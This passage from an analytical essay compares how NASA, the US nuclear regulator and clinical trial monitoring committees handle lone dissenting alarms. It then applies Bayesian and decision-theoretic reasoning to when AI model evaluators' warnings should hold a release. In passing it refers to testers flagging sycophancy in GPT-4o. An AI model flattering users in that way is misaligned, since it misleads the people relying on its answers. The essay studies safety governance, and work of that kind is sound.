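NASA concluded that gas had built up inside Avcoat, the shield material meant to char and wear away evenly, because the material was not permeable enough to let the gas escape. By then the capsule for the next mission, Artemis II, already had its shield. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the team that reviewed the investigation, told Wattles that this shield was even less permeable than the first. NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's path. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) reports that the new path cut the shield's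 exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13.

Camarda thought this was a serious mistake. NASA was relying on a computer model that could predict when cracks might start, but not how they would grow or when large pieces would break off. He also argued that 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces lost on Artemis I had come off during the first burst of heating, so changing the later part of the path would do little. He wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first, Scientific American reported. Dan Rasky, who had worked on heat shields at NASA for more than 30 years, also opposed flying a crew and compared the situation to standing at the edge of a cliff in fog.

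Camarda wrote that some engineers filed a formal dissent after a 2014 test flight, when NASA was planning to replace the shield's honeycomb structure with large blocks, and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. If that is true, the engineers had used the procedure to give a useful warning years before the damage occurred. But the honeycomb wasn't clearly the safe choice, because NASA had found cracks in its seams and thought it might be too weak for a return from the Moon.

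On 8 January 2026, Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, held a three-hour meeting about the shield, which he said was meant to gauge dissenting opinions. Olivas arrived with serious doubts, but the meeting persuaded him. He accepted that the model could not predict how cracks would grow, but it had matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield. Camarda still disagreed. He said he had only one day to study the documents and no chance to present his case, and that Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision to fly was final.

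If Camarda's account is right, NASA used the meeting more to explain its decision to critics than to reconsider it. Isaacman said the meeting had reaffirmed his confidence in NASA's engineers. NASA officials later said the mission managers had decided unanimously to launch, but that didn't mean all the experts agreed. Camarda had left the agency in 2019 and had no vote. He also wrote that the head of the independent review team had told its members their report would contain no dissenting opinions, a practice with some parallels in clinical trials.

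Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned safely on 10 April. After its first inspections, NASA (2026) said that the loss of charred material was "significantly reduced". In October, after more analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. The shield had 9 damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA credited the new path with reducing cracking and material loss to about a tenth of their earlier levels (figures from EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss*, 2026).

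The crew's safe return is weak evidence against Camarda, who had said before the landing that he expected them to survive. He feared NASA would treat a safe flight as proof that it made decisions well. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but shared this fear, and said people who get lucky sometimes convince themselves they were good.

The condition of the shield is much better evidence. Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, had predicted in *Artemis II's last test* (National Geographic) that some material might come off, but much less than on Artemis I. Camarda had predicted that the new path would do little and thought the second shield more prone to break up than the first. The drop from 103 spots to 9 strongly favours NASA on that point. It doesn't settle whether NASA knew enough in January to risk four lives, since the agency still had no model for predicting how the cracks would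 grow. NASA also accepted part of the criticism in practice, because it plans to use more permeable Avcoat on later missions.

### Dissent inside a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. Its staff have two formal ways to disagree with the agency's decisions. They can use the non-concurrence process while a document, such as an inspection report, is still in draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The table compares NASA's 2024 rules with the NRC's procedures as they worked in the 2010s.

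| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A project decision or action | A document in draft | A position the agency has adopted |
| What the objector provides | Reasons, in a memo written with the other side | Written reasons, which the responsible managers answer | Written reasons |
| Who decides | The next manager up, then others as far as the Administrator | The official who signs the document | A senior manager, after a panel of three reports |
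| Appeal | Yes, at each level | No separate appeal, but the employee can later file a Differing Professional Opinion | Yes, usually to the agency's top staff official |
| Does the decision wait? | If possible, but the manager may proceed at risk | The official considers the objection before signing | Not automatically |

NASA and the NRC differ most in who hears a dissent. At NASA, it goes up through managers who may have helped shape the decision or may want the project finished on time. The NRC sends a Differing Professional Opinion to a panel of three people who were not involved in the original decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. This makes the hearing fairer but slower. A panel that takes months would suit a dispute about a reactor that will run for decades better than a dispute about an AI model due for release in six days.

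Michael Peck used both procedures at Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear plant where he was the NRC's senior resident inspector. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than part of its licence allowed for. Peck refused to concur with an inspection report in 2012 and filed a Differing Professional Opinion in 2013, arguing that the reactors should shut down until the operator showed that they met the licence terms. The reactors kept running while the agency considered his objections. The panel disagreed with him in 2014, and the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal that September.

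Peck and the agency were partly answering different questions. Peck said the operator had not shown what its licence required it to show. The agency replied that the plant was safe because engineers studying a larger fault had already found that it could withstand at least as much shaking as was expected. METR drew the same distinction when it rejected Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 but accepted the conclusion. Whether Peck should have won depends on whether the operator had to prove compliance to keep running the plant or Peck had to prove danger to make it stop.

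Peck's case doesn't show how often dissenters prevail, and even a full count of formal cases could mislead. Hyde and colleagues wrote that NASA's technical authorities are expected to find people who disagree and try to settle the matter before anyone files a formal dissent. Suppose staff raise 100 objections, managers accept 60 after a conversation, and dissenters win 4 of the 40 that become formal. The formal success rate would be 10 per cent, although 64 of the 100 objections had changed a decision.

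## How do clinical trials treat a lone alarm?

A clinical trial can treat two lone alarms in opposite ways. If one doctor suspects that an experimental drug has made a patient seriously ill, the company testing the drug may have to tell regulators within days, even if it disagrees with the doctor. But a member of the committee overseeing the trial who alone thinks the drug is killing people has to persuade her colleagues, and people outside the committee may never learn that she objected.

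The two rules can coexist because they govern different decisions. The doctor's suspicion goes to a regulator but doesn't stop the trial. The committee can recommend ending the trial, and if it does so because of a false alarm, future patients may lose a useful drug.

### The only people who see the results

In a typical large trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually doesn't see the results for each group either, because people who know which treatment is ahead may run the trial differently. An independent data monitoring committee, mostly doctors with at least one statistician, does see them, and it compares the benefits, illnesses and deaths in each group as the trial goes on.

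After each review, the committee advises the sponsor to continue the trial, change it or stop it. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the sponsor makes the final decision. But a sponsor who rejects the committee's advice must overrule the only people who have studied the evidence, which is much harder than overruling one of several groups of advisers.

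Sponsors can also pressure a committee before it gives its advice. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) describes how the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute did this during the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials. The institute was unwilling to let the monitoring committee discuss its recommendations without institute staff present, and at times it pressed the committee about what to recommend. The institute has since allowed private sessions.

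### Less proof for harm than for benefit

The more often a committee checks a trial's results, the more likely it is to see an effect that isn't there. If it tested for a difference ten times at the usual 5 per cent level, a drug that did nothing would appear to help or harm patients at least once in about 19 per cent of trials. Statisticians therefore set a boundary in advance for each check, which is how large the difference between the groups must be before the committee considers stopping the trial. They measure it in standard errors, which estimate how much the difference tends to vary by chance.

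A trial can require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) give the example of MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure. The committee would consider stopping for benefit only if survival was better by 3.5 standard errors, but for harm, 2.6 was enough at first. At any single look, a drug with no effect on survival would cross the boundary for benefit by chance about once in 4,300 times, and the initial boundary for harm about once in 215. The designers had a particular reason to watch for harm, because doctors had avoided giving this type of drug to people with heart failure in case it made them worse. Metoprolol crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through the trial.

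The FDA's draft endorses this approach in general: "it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm". If a committee wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may start giving everyone a drug that doesn't work, whereas wrongly stopping it for harm deprives patients of a treatment not yet shown to be useful.

The argument is weaker for a drug that doctors already prescribe widely. Stopping the trial protects its participants but may not convince anyone else, so thousands of other patients may keep taking the drug. For this reason DeMets, Pocock and Julian would ask for stronger evidence of harm when a treatment is already in use. They would also ask for stronger evidence if the drug had other benefits, such as relieving symptoms.

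Even when the boundary for harm is closer than the one for benefit, whoever fears the drug still carries the burden of persuasion, because the trial normally continues while the results stay between the two. ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol, shows why committees accept this. Early on, more patients were dying on atenolol than without it, by about 2 standard errors. The committee let the trial continue, and after it had followed 16,000 patients, atenolol turned out to reduce deaths by 15 per cent. DeMets, Pocock and Julian say reversals this large are uncommon, but a committee that acted on the early trend would have rejected a drug that saved lives.

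### CAST: which group is which?

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors assumed that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, compared three such drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) with a placebo.

The trial's designers planned a one-sided test, for benefit only, because proving harm was not the trial's main purpose. The monitoring committee changed the plan at a meeting in March 1987, before any patients had enrolled. According to DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006), in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, it asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a symmetric boundary for harm. The committee called the harm boundary "advisory" so that it could stop the trial for harm before the results crossed it.

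The committee used that boundary much earlier than anyone expected. The table gives the number of sudden deaths at each stage.

| Date and patients | On the drugs | On placebo | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs | 19 | 3 | Continued, without asking which group was which |
| The same date, with late reports added | 22 | 10 | Did not have these figures |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | 33 | 9 | Recommended stopping both drugs |
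| April 1991, first two weeks on moricizine | 12 | 3 | Continued for three months |
| July 1991, first two weeks on moricizine | 15 | 3 | Recommended stopping moricizine |

In September 1988 the committee saw the groups labelled only as Drug X and Drug Y. It had chosen the labels to keep itself objective, and could have asked for the real names at any time. But the 22 deaths were only about 5 per cent of the number it expected by the end of the trial, so it decided to meet again in six months.

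The committee's decision to wait was defensible. The gap between 19 and 3 deaths would have crossed the boundary for harm, but clinics had not yet reported some of the deaths, and with those included the gap was between 22 and 10, which would not have crossed it. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, the late reports would have weakened its evidence, and doctors who believed in the drugs would have had good reason to ignore the result.

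The committee could still have asked for the labels and the missing reports immediately. This would not have delayed the trial, just as photographing Columbia's wing would not have delayed its mission. Instead, staff at the trial's coordinating centre noticed in January 1989 that the results were getting worse and told the sponsor, which told the committee's chair. By April, at least 11 more patients on the drugs had died suddenly. In total, 56 patients on encainide or flecainide had died from any cause, compared with 22 on placebo.

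Many specialists now oppose hiding the treatment labels from monitoring committees. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017) report in *Data monitoring committees* that a panel from universities, industry and government thought the practice counterproductive and possibly dangerous to patients. A committee allowed to act sooner on harm than on benefit can't do so if it doesn't know which of the two it is seeing.

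The committee was right to separate moricizine from the other two drugs, since the few results for it in 1989 slightly favoured it. Until then, every patient had taken an active drug during the first two weeks, while doctors checked whether it suppressed the extra beats, so nobody could tell whether the drug was causing the early deaths. The committee also had the trial redesigned so that some patients took a placebo in that period, and this comparison exposed the danger of moricizine.

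### VIGOR: an excess with two explanations

In the VIGOR trial, Merck tested whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older one, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part, half on each drug. According to documents that NPR reported in 2006, the monitoring committee learned in November 1999 that 79 patients on Vioxx had suffered serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. In December the risk on Vioxx was still about twice as high, and the committee let the trial continue.

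Chance was an unlikely explanation, because a split as uneven as 79 to 41 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials if the two drugs were equally safe. The difference was about 3.5 standard errors, well past the 2.6 at which the MERIT-HF committee would have considered stopping for harm. The comparison is rough, because MERIT-HF's boundary applied only to deaths, while VIGOR's committee was watching for many different problems, some of which would differ between the groups by chance. VIGOR also had no agreed plan for analysing heart problems, and the committee asked for one in December.

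The committee's main difficulty was that VIGOR had no placebo group. Naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does, so the committee could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Vioxx also had a real benefit, since by the end of the trial 56 patients taking it had developed a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar problem, compared with 121 on naproxen. The FDA's current draft gives some support to such a committee, saying that when a drug seems to be working, a committee may want a more precise measure of a possible harm before it acts.

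But the missing placebo mattered more for judging Vioxx in general than for protecting the people in the trial. Whichever explanation was right, a patient on Vioxx was about twice as likely to have serious heart trouble or die as one on the alternative. The committee could also have considered steps short of stopping the trial. The FDA's draft mentions telling participants about a new risk, or changing who may take part if the danger seems concentrated in one group.

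VIGOR ended with 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group, which VIGOR lacked, found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. That result undermined the claim that naproxen explained the whole difference, but it came almost five years after the committee's decision.

The committee's chair had financial ties to Merck. Ellenberg wrote that this led many people to believe, "fairly or unfairly", that the chair might have examined the safety data less rigorously than he should have. Nobody can show that the ties changed the decision. They would matter most if another member had wanted to stop the trial, because she would have had to argue for stopping in a discussion the chair led.

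### Consensus or votes?

Early monitoring committees sometimes voted. In May 1970 the committee for the Coronary Drug Project, a large US trial in men who had survived a heart attack, considered whether to stop giving some of them high doses of oestrogen. It voted 10 to 1, with two abstentions, to stop for men at higher risk, and then 7 to 5, with one abstention, to continue for men at lower risk.

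The next day a senior policy board accepted the first decision but overturned the second, siding with the five members who had lost the vote. Among men at lower risk, those on oestrogen were slightly less likely to die than those on placebo, but 6.7 per cent of them had suffered a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 2.9 per cent on placebo.

Wittes, Fleming and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Data Monitoring Committee* that a committee should act as a single body and reach its recommendations by consensus, without a vote. Its minutes should record the recommendation and, if necessary, the reasons for it, but not which member held which opinion. No one should make an electronic recording of the meeting. NASA, by contrast, includes formal dissents in a project's records.

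Requiring consensus can help a committee member who raises a lone alarm, because the other four need her agreement and so have to answer her rather than simply outvote her. Fleming and colleagues expect the chair to draw out every member's views and make sure the committee deals with each relevant concern. They report broad success with this method, though as experienced committee members they were partly judging their own work.

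Trials also hide a dissent to keep the sponsor from learning how the results look. If the sponsor learned that one member wanted to stop for harm, it would know that the results were leaning against the drug. It might then change the trial, or its staff might treat patients differently, which would make the final result less reliable. This reason doesn't apply to an AI company's release decision, because the chief executive can already see all the test results.

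Members may also speak more freely if no one can quote them later. Fleming and colleagues note that several committee members have been sued or required to give evidence in lawsuits. A member who raised a doubt and then dropped it might reasonably fear that it would be brought up in court years later.

When a committee decides by consensus, however, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was narrow or easy. If the oestrogen committee had reported only that it agreed to continue treating men at lower risk, the policy board would have had less reason to look closely. A committee can also reach consensus because the last objector got tired. Unless someone records who raised an alarm, nobody can later check which members tended to be right.

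The FDA does not go as far as Wittes and colleagues. Its 2006 guidance, which like all FDA guidance is not binding, says sponsors will typically want a chair who can integrate different points of view and move the committee towards consensus. The 2024 draft recommends that a committee's charter distinguish voting from non-voting members, so it evidently doesn't rule out votes. It also recommends minutes of every meeting, with separate minutes for the closed part, and a written report to the sponsor. If the committee wants no changes, the report can be one sentence saying the trial should continue as designed. The draft's advice on minutes doesn't say whether to record minority opinions.

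A committee could keep most of the advantages of both approaches by recording a minority view and its reasons anonymously and sealing the note until the trial ends. The sponsor would learn nothing early, and the FDA, which may ask for a committee's records after a trial, could see how close the decision had been. Wittes and colleagues might still object that members would start writing for the record instead of trying to agree. That risk seems smaller than the risk of losing all record of a correct warning.

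### One doctor's suspicion

A patient's doctor has a much easier task than a committee member. Under ICH E2A, a standard that drug regulators and companies agreed internationally in 1994, the sponsor must quickly report any serious and unexpected reaction during a trial if *either* the doctor or the sponsor reasonably suspects that the drug caused it. A serious reaction is one that, for example, kills a patient, threatens their life or puts them in hospital. An unexpected one does not match what the sponsor has already told doctors about the drug. The sponsor has 7 days to make a first report if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise.

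Suppose a patient's liver fails during a trial of an arthritis drug. The doctor treating her suspects the drug, but the sponsor blames a virus. Under ICH E2A, the sponsor still has to report the case. The doctor's burden of production is small. She has to describe what happened and have some reasonable ground for suspicion, but she doesn't have to persuade the sponsor.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, explicitly forbids a sponsor to downgrade the doctor's judgment about whether the drug was responsible. A sponsor who disagrees must include both opinions in the report. The regulator therefore receives the alarm together with the sponsor's objection, and the sponsor can't block the alarm by disagreeing with it.

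How much can be learned from a single report depends on the illness. The FDA's draft gives Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, as an example of an event where one case can point to a drug. Older people have heart attacks anyway, so a single heart attack in an older patient isn't enough to implicate the drug. To learn whether the drug is causing heart attacks, someone has to compare how often they occur in the drug and control groups.

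CAST shows how poorly single reports can reveal a drug's harm when the same harm is already common among the patients. Its patients had all survived a heart attack, and doctors expected some of them to die suddenly. A doctor who lost a patient had little reason to blame a drug she believed was protective, and she would have been guessing if she had. Only a comparison of the drug and placebo groups could show that the drugs were killing people.

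### Why the FDA trusted sponsors more

Before 2010, the FDA received many reports of illnesses that patients might well have developed without the drug. In September 2010 it issued a rule to reduce them, effective from March 2011. According to CTTI (2021), a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, sponsors were no longer to send a rapid report about a single case if there was little reason to believe that the drug had caused it. CTTI listed among the rule's aims a higher reporting threshold for sponsors and an end to uninformative reports of individual cases.

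Doctors still report serious events to the sponsor and give their opinion of the cause, but in the United States the sponsor now decides whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. A reasonable possibility requires some evidence of a causal link. For illnesses common among the patients in a trial, the sponsor is supposed to look at many cases together and report them if they occur more often in patients taking the drug.

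The FDA had good reason to give the sponsor this role, because a doctor may see only a few patients in a trial, while the sponsor receives reports from every clinic and often from other trials of the same drug. But the sponsor also wants to sell the drug, so the rule lets the party with the strongest interest in dismissing an alarm decide whether it goes further. The EU accepts more useless reports to avoid that conflict of interest.

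### The reports that told the FDA nothing new

Sponsors did not report less in response to the new rule. FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin tested its effect in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), using a random sample of 160 rapid reports that sponsors had submitted in 2015. About 86 per cent of the reports either failed to meet the FDA's criteria or were uninformative, according to Mezher's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (2016).

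Of the 160 reports in the sample, 54 per cent described side effects that the sponsor had already listed as expected. Only 38 met all three criteria for rapid reporting, which are that the reaction is serious, unexpected and suspected to come from the drug. Sixteen of those 38 concerned events that doctors would anticipate in such patients with or without the drug, which leaves 22 informative reports, or 14 per cent of the sample. With a sample this small, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 9 to 20 per cent.

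The FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year between 2006 and 2014. At the rate Jarow and Khozin's team found, about 2,400 of those would have been informative. The yearly number had risen slightly since the new rule. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* quoted Jarow's complaint that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

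The study measured how much regulators learned from each report, not how often the doctors' suspicions were correct, so the 86 per cent is not a false-alarm rate. When a sponsor reports a known side effect, the drug may well have caused it, and the report is useless only because the FDA already knew. Likewise, an "informative" report does not establish that the drug caused the harm.

Judging by the figures, much of the waste also seems to have had little to do with trusting a lone doctor. A clerk with the list of known side effects could have removed the largest group of useless reports without judging the cause of any event. This would have cut the sample by more than half, and the doctors who filed the remaining reports would still not have had to convince the sponsor.

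Jarow and Khozin's team blamed the continuing flood of reports partly on differences between countries' rules, fear of lawsuits and unclear thresholds for reporting groups of cases. All three encourage sponsors to report. Sending the FDA a pointless report takes a company little time, but wrongly withholding one may lead to a lawsuit. The FDA had allowed sponsors to dismiss weak alarms, but many had good reasons to report them anyway.

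### The rules in 2026

The FDA has since looked for ways to have people outside the sponsor's staff compare the cases. Its 2024 draft would let a data monitoring committee, or another independent group, review serious events across a trial and advise the sponsor when to report them. The committee would then work in both systems, judging whether to recommend stopping a trial and whether a series of single cases adds up to a warning. The document was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

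The EU still bars sponsors from downgrading a doctor's suspicion, so the same alarm can be handled differently there than in the US. If a doctor in Lyon suspects that a trial drug caused an unexpected heart attack, the sponsor must report the case quickly even if it disagrees. In Boston, the sponsor may decide that one heart attack proves nothing and wait until it can compare the trial groups.

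## How likely is a lone alarm to be right, and when is it worth acting on?

A doctor's weak suspicion may be worth reporting to a regulator but not worth stopping a trial for. Deciding how far to act on a lone alarm requires estimating how likely it is to be right and comparing the harm of acting on a false alarm with the harm of ignoring a true one.

### One alarm and four silences

Suppose five evaluators examine a new AI model, and 2 per cent of models like it are dangerous. Each evaluator has a 60 per cent chance of flagging a dangerous model (its sensitivity) and a 5 per cent chance of flagging a safe one (its false-alarm rate). One evaluator flags the model and four don't.

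Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to use with odds. A 2 per cent chance means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. An evaluator is 12 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one (0.6 divided by 0.05), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 12. Silence is evidence too. An evaluator stays silent about 40 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of safe ones, so each silence multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.421:

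0.0204 × 12 × 0.421⁴ ≈ 0.0077

These odds correspond to a probability of about 0.8 per cent. The model looks less likely to be dangerous than it did before testing, because the four evaluators that raised no alarm outweigh the one that did. Out of 10,000 such models, about 15 dangerous ones and 1,996 safe ones would draw exactly one alarm.

The alarm still matters. If all five evaluators had stayed silent, the chance of danger would have been about 0.03 per cent, so the alarm made it nearly 30 times higher. A second alarm would raise it to 18 per cent.

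The calculation changes if only the evaluator who objected could have seen the problem. For example, she may have held long conversations with the model while the others ran automated tests that could not detect what worried her. Their silence is then no evidence about her concern, so the odds are 0.0204 × 12, a probability of about 20 per cent.

| How many of the four silent evaluators could have seen the problem | Chance that the model is dangerous |
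|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 9% |
| Two | 4% |
| Three | 1.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The first thing to ask about a lone alarm is whether the other evaluators looked at the same thing. The answer can change the probability that the alarm is right by a factor of about 25, and someone can often find it out in an afternoon. The GPT-4o testers had a strong case because nobody else's tests measured sycophancy. The biosecurity tester in the earlier example has a weaker one because her four colleagues repeated her sessions. Their not raising the alarm should count heavily against her unless they lacked the experience to recognise which mistakes usually make a beginner fail.

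Even a small chance that the other evaluators couldn't have detected the danger makes a lone alarm more credible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger, if it exists, is of a kind that only the evaluator who raised the alarm could detect. The probability that the danger is real then rises from 0.8 to about 3 per cent.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the evaluator raises false alarms. If she flags 20 per cent of safe models instead of 5 per cent, her alarm multiplies the odds of danger by only 3, and the chance of danger is about 6 per cent even if nobody else could have seen the problem. A company can't know which rate is closer to hers unless it keeps a record of her false alarms.

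### Lone alarms in breast screening

Breast screening provides real figures for a similar situation. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, both join a programme director in a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added a program that could also send a case to the meeting on its own. The radiologists did not see its results before the meeting.

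The study covered 15,356 women and found 115 cancers, a rate of 0.75 per cent. Subtracting one published total from another gives the results for cases where the readers disagreed.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software and at least one radiologist | 362 | 92 | 25% |
| The software alone | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
| One or both radiologists, but not the software | 1,041 | 13 | 1.2% |

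Of the women whose mammograms were flagged only by the software, 1.2 per cent were found to have cancer, slightly more than the average for the study. The fact that neither of the two radiologists had flagged the mammogram offset most of the evidence from the software. The true share may be higher, because the study counted a flag as false if the meeting that reviewed it decided against further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that investigators in an earlier Swedish trial worried that radiologists too often disagreed with the software when it was right.

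The German programme acted on these weak alarms in stages. The 861 extra cases went to a meeting, which led to 149 extra recalls, and 10 of those women had cancer. A 1.2 per cent chance of cancer was enough to justify a short discussion, which narrowed the group to women with a nearly 7 per cent chance before any were recalled for more tests.

The software was also better at detecting invasive lobular cancers, which often grow without forming a clear lump. It flagged 13 of 14, while the average radiologist flagged 7. A lone flag from the software therefore deserves more weight if it points to a possible lobular cancer. But the software missed 4 of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, so the lack of a flag was less reassuring for those.

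### What a needless hold costs

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *c* the cost of holding a safe model needlessly, and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. A hold is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. The expected cost of releasing the model is *pL*. The hold is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

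*p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*)

If a wrong release is 10 times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The company should then hold the model on a lone alarm if only the objector could have seen the danger (20 per cent), but not if all five looked (0.8 per cent). If a wrong release is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and the company should hold the model in both cases. It should also hold every model until it has been tested, because the chance of danger before testing is 2 per cent.

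A ratio of 1,000 is plausible. If a two-week delay costs $200 million, a catastrophe costing $200 billion is 1,000 times worse, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on that scale. But most models are much less than 2 per cent likely to cause such a catastrophe, and the probability of a modest harm shouldn't be combined with the cost of an extreme one. If the chance starts at 1 in 10,000, a lone alarm raises it to 0.12 per cent when only the objector could have seen the danger, which is just enough to justify a hold. When all five evaluators looked, the chance falls to 0.004 per cent, far too low to justify one.

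The formula also assumes that the hold works. If investigators would find a real danger only half the time, the 9 per cent threshold rises to about 17 per cent. If they learn nothing and the model launches anyway, the hold achieves nothing, however likely the danger is. That happened to the biosecurity tester under the rule that gave her the burden of persuasion.

Escalation is worthwhile at a lower chance of danger than a hold because it causes a smaller loss. Suppose that loss is a hundredth of the loss from a hold, and the decision-maker would stop half of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones. With *L* = 10*c*, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 0.2 per cent. An alarm with a 0.8 per cent chance of being right should therefore go to the decision-maker, although it would not justify a hold on its own.

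Escalation works only if the decision-maker can learn something new. An executive who rereads the same five reports should reach the same 0.8 per cent and release the model, so escalating would waste everyone's time. If she instead asks what each evaluator tested, she might discover that four of them couldn't have seen the problem. But if she is nervous and would also hold 5 per cent of the safe models sent to her, the threshold for escalation rises to about 1.2 per cent. This alarm, at 0.8 per cent, should then not reach her.

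### How many alarms should stop a release?

A company could decide in advance how many alarms it needs before it acts. The table uses the original five evaluators and assumes that they all examine the same thing and make mistakes independently. The last two columns show the total losses from both kinds of mistake over 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous.

| Alarms needed for a hold | Dangerous models caught | Safe models held | Total cost if *L* = 10*c* | Total cost if *L* = 1,000*c* |
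|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 23% | 224*c* | 427*c* |
| Two of five | 91% | 2.3% | 40*c* | 1,763*c* |
| Three of five | 68% | 0.1% | 65*c* | 6,350*c* |
| All five | 8% | Almost none | 184*c* | 18,445*c* |

With five evaluators, requiring two alarms before holding a release is the best rule when a wrong release is 10 times as bad as a needless hold. Holding on any single alarm becomes best when a wrong release is more than about 130 times as bad. Requiring a majority is best only when a wrong release is less than about 5 times as bad, which is a strange assumption for a safety review.

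In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same choice in companies. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", where one approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. With two of the evaluators above, a hierarchy would release 16 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones. A polyarchy would release 64 per cent of dangerous models and nearly all the safe ones.

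A single evaluator would release 40 per cent of the dangerous models, and adding a second reviewer would let more of them through if either one can approve. A company could create this kind of polyarchy by accident if it lets a launch team that has failed to convince one reviewer try another. A second opinion after an alarm helps only if the first still counts, though asking for one looks careful either way.

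Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), works out how much agreement a committee should require, given the cost of each error and of the evaluations themselves. The cost of evaluation matters for AI companies because they can gather opinions in stages. A company could start with two evaluators and bring in three more only if the first two disagree.

### Why evaluators might keep quiet

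The figures for "any one of five" assume that evaluators report what they see. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why people may not do so when a decision must be unanimous. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, since otherwise the jury can't convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may reason that, if her vote matters, 11 other people must have seen signs of guilt, and so vote guilty against her own reading of the evidence. In the paper's model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and larger juries may convict more innocent people.

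The same thing can happen if one flag blocks a release. An evaluator with a worrying result knows that her flag will change the decision only if the other four stay silent. In that case the chance of danger would be 0.8 per cent, and if *L* is 10*c*, she should let the release go ahead. But the others may be staying silent for the same reason, which makes their silence weaker evidence of safety, so she should sometimes flag her result.

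For the five evaluators above, these two considerations balance when each reports about 36 per cent of her worrying results. The panel then catches 70 per cent of dangerous models instead of 99 per cent, and flags 9 per cent of safe ones instead of 23 per cent. The total cost is about 144*c* per 1,000 models, which is lower than the 224*c* when everyone flags every worrying result, but much higher than the 40*c* when everyone is honest and two flags are needed.

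None of this applies if a wrong release does 1,000 times as much harm as a hold. A 0.8 per cent chance of danger then easily justifies blocking a release, so an evaluator who weighs the harms this way should always report what she sees.

Peter Coughlan replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) by modeling juries that can talk before voting or end in a mistrial if they split. Under fairly general conditions, these jurors have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. A hold resembles a mistrial because it doesn't settle the result, so an evaluator can be open about a doubt. However, Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that a unanimity rule seemed to encourage discussion less than people had thought.

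### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe what goes wrong when several well-meaning people can each act alone. Suppose five countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air, but doing so would be harmful. Each country estimates the harm with some random error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each country has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. Adding more countries makes a mistake more likely, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

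The same problem arises when each person can *block* something good, except that the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. If each of five evaluators could veto a release, the 23 per cent of safe models they would block would be an example of the unilateralist's curse.

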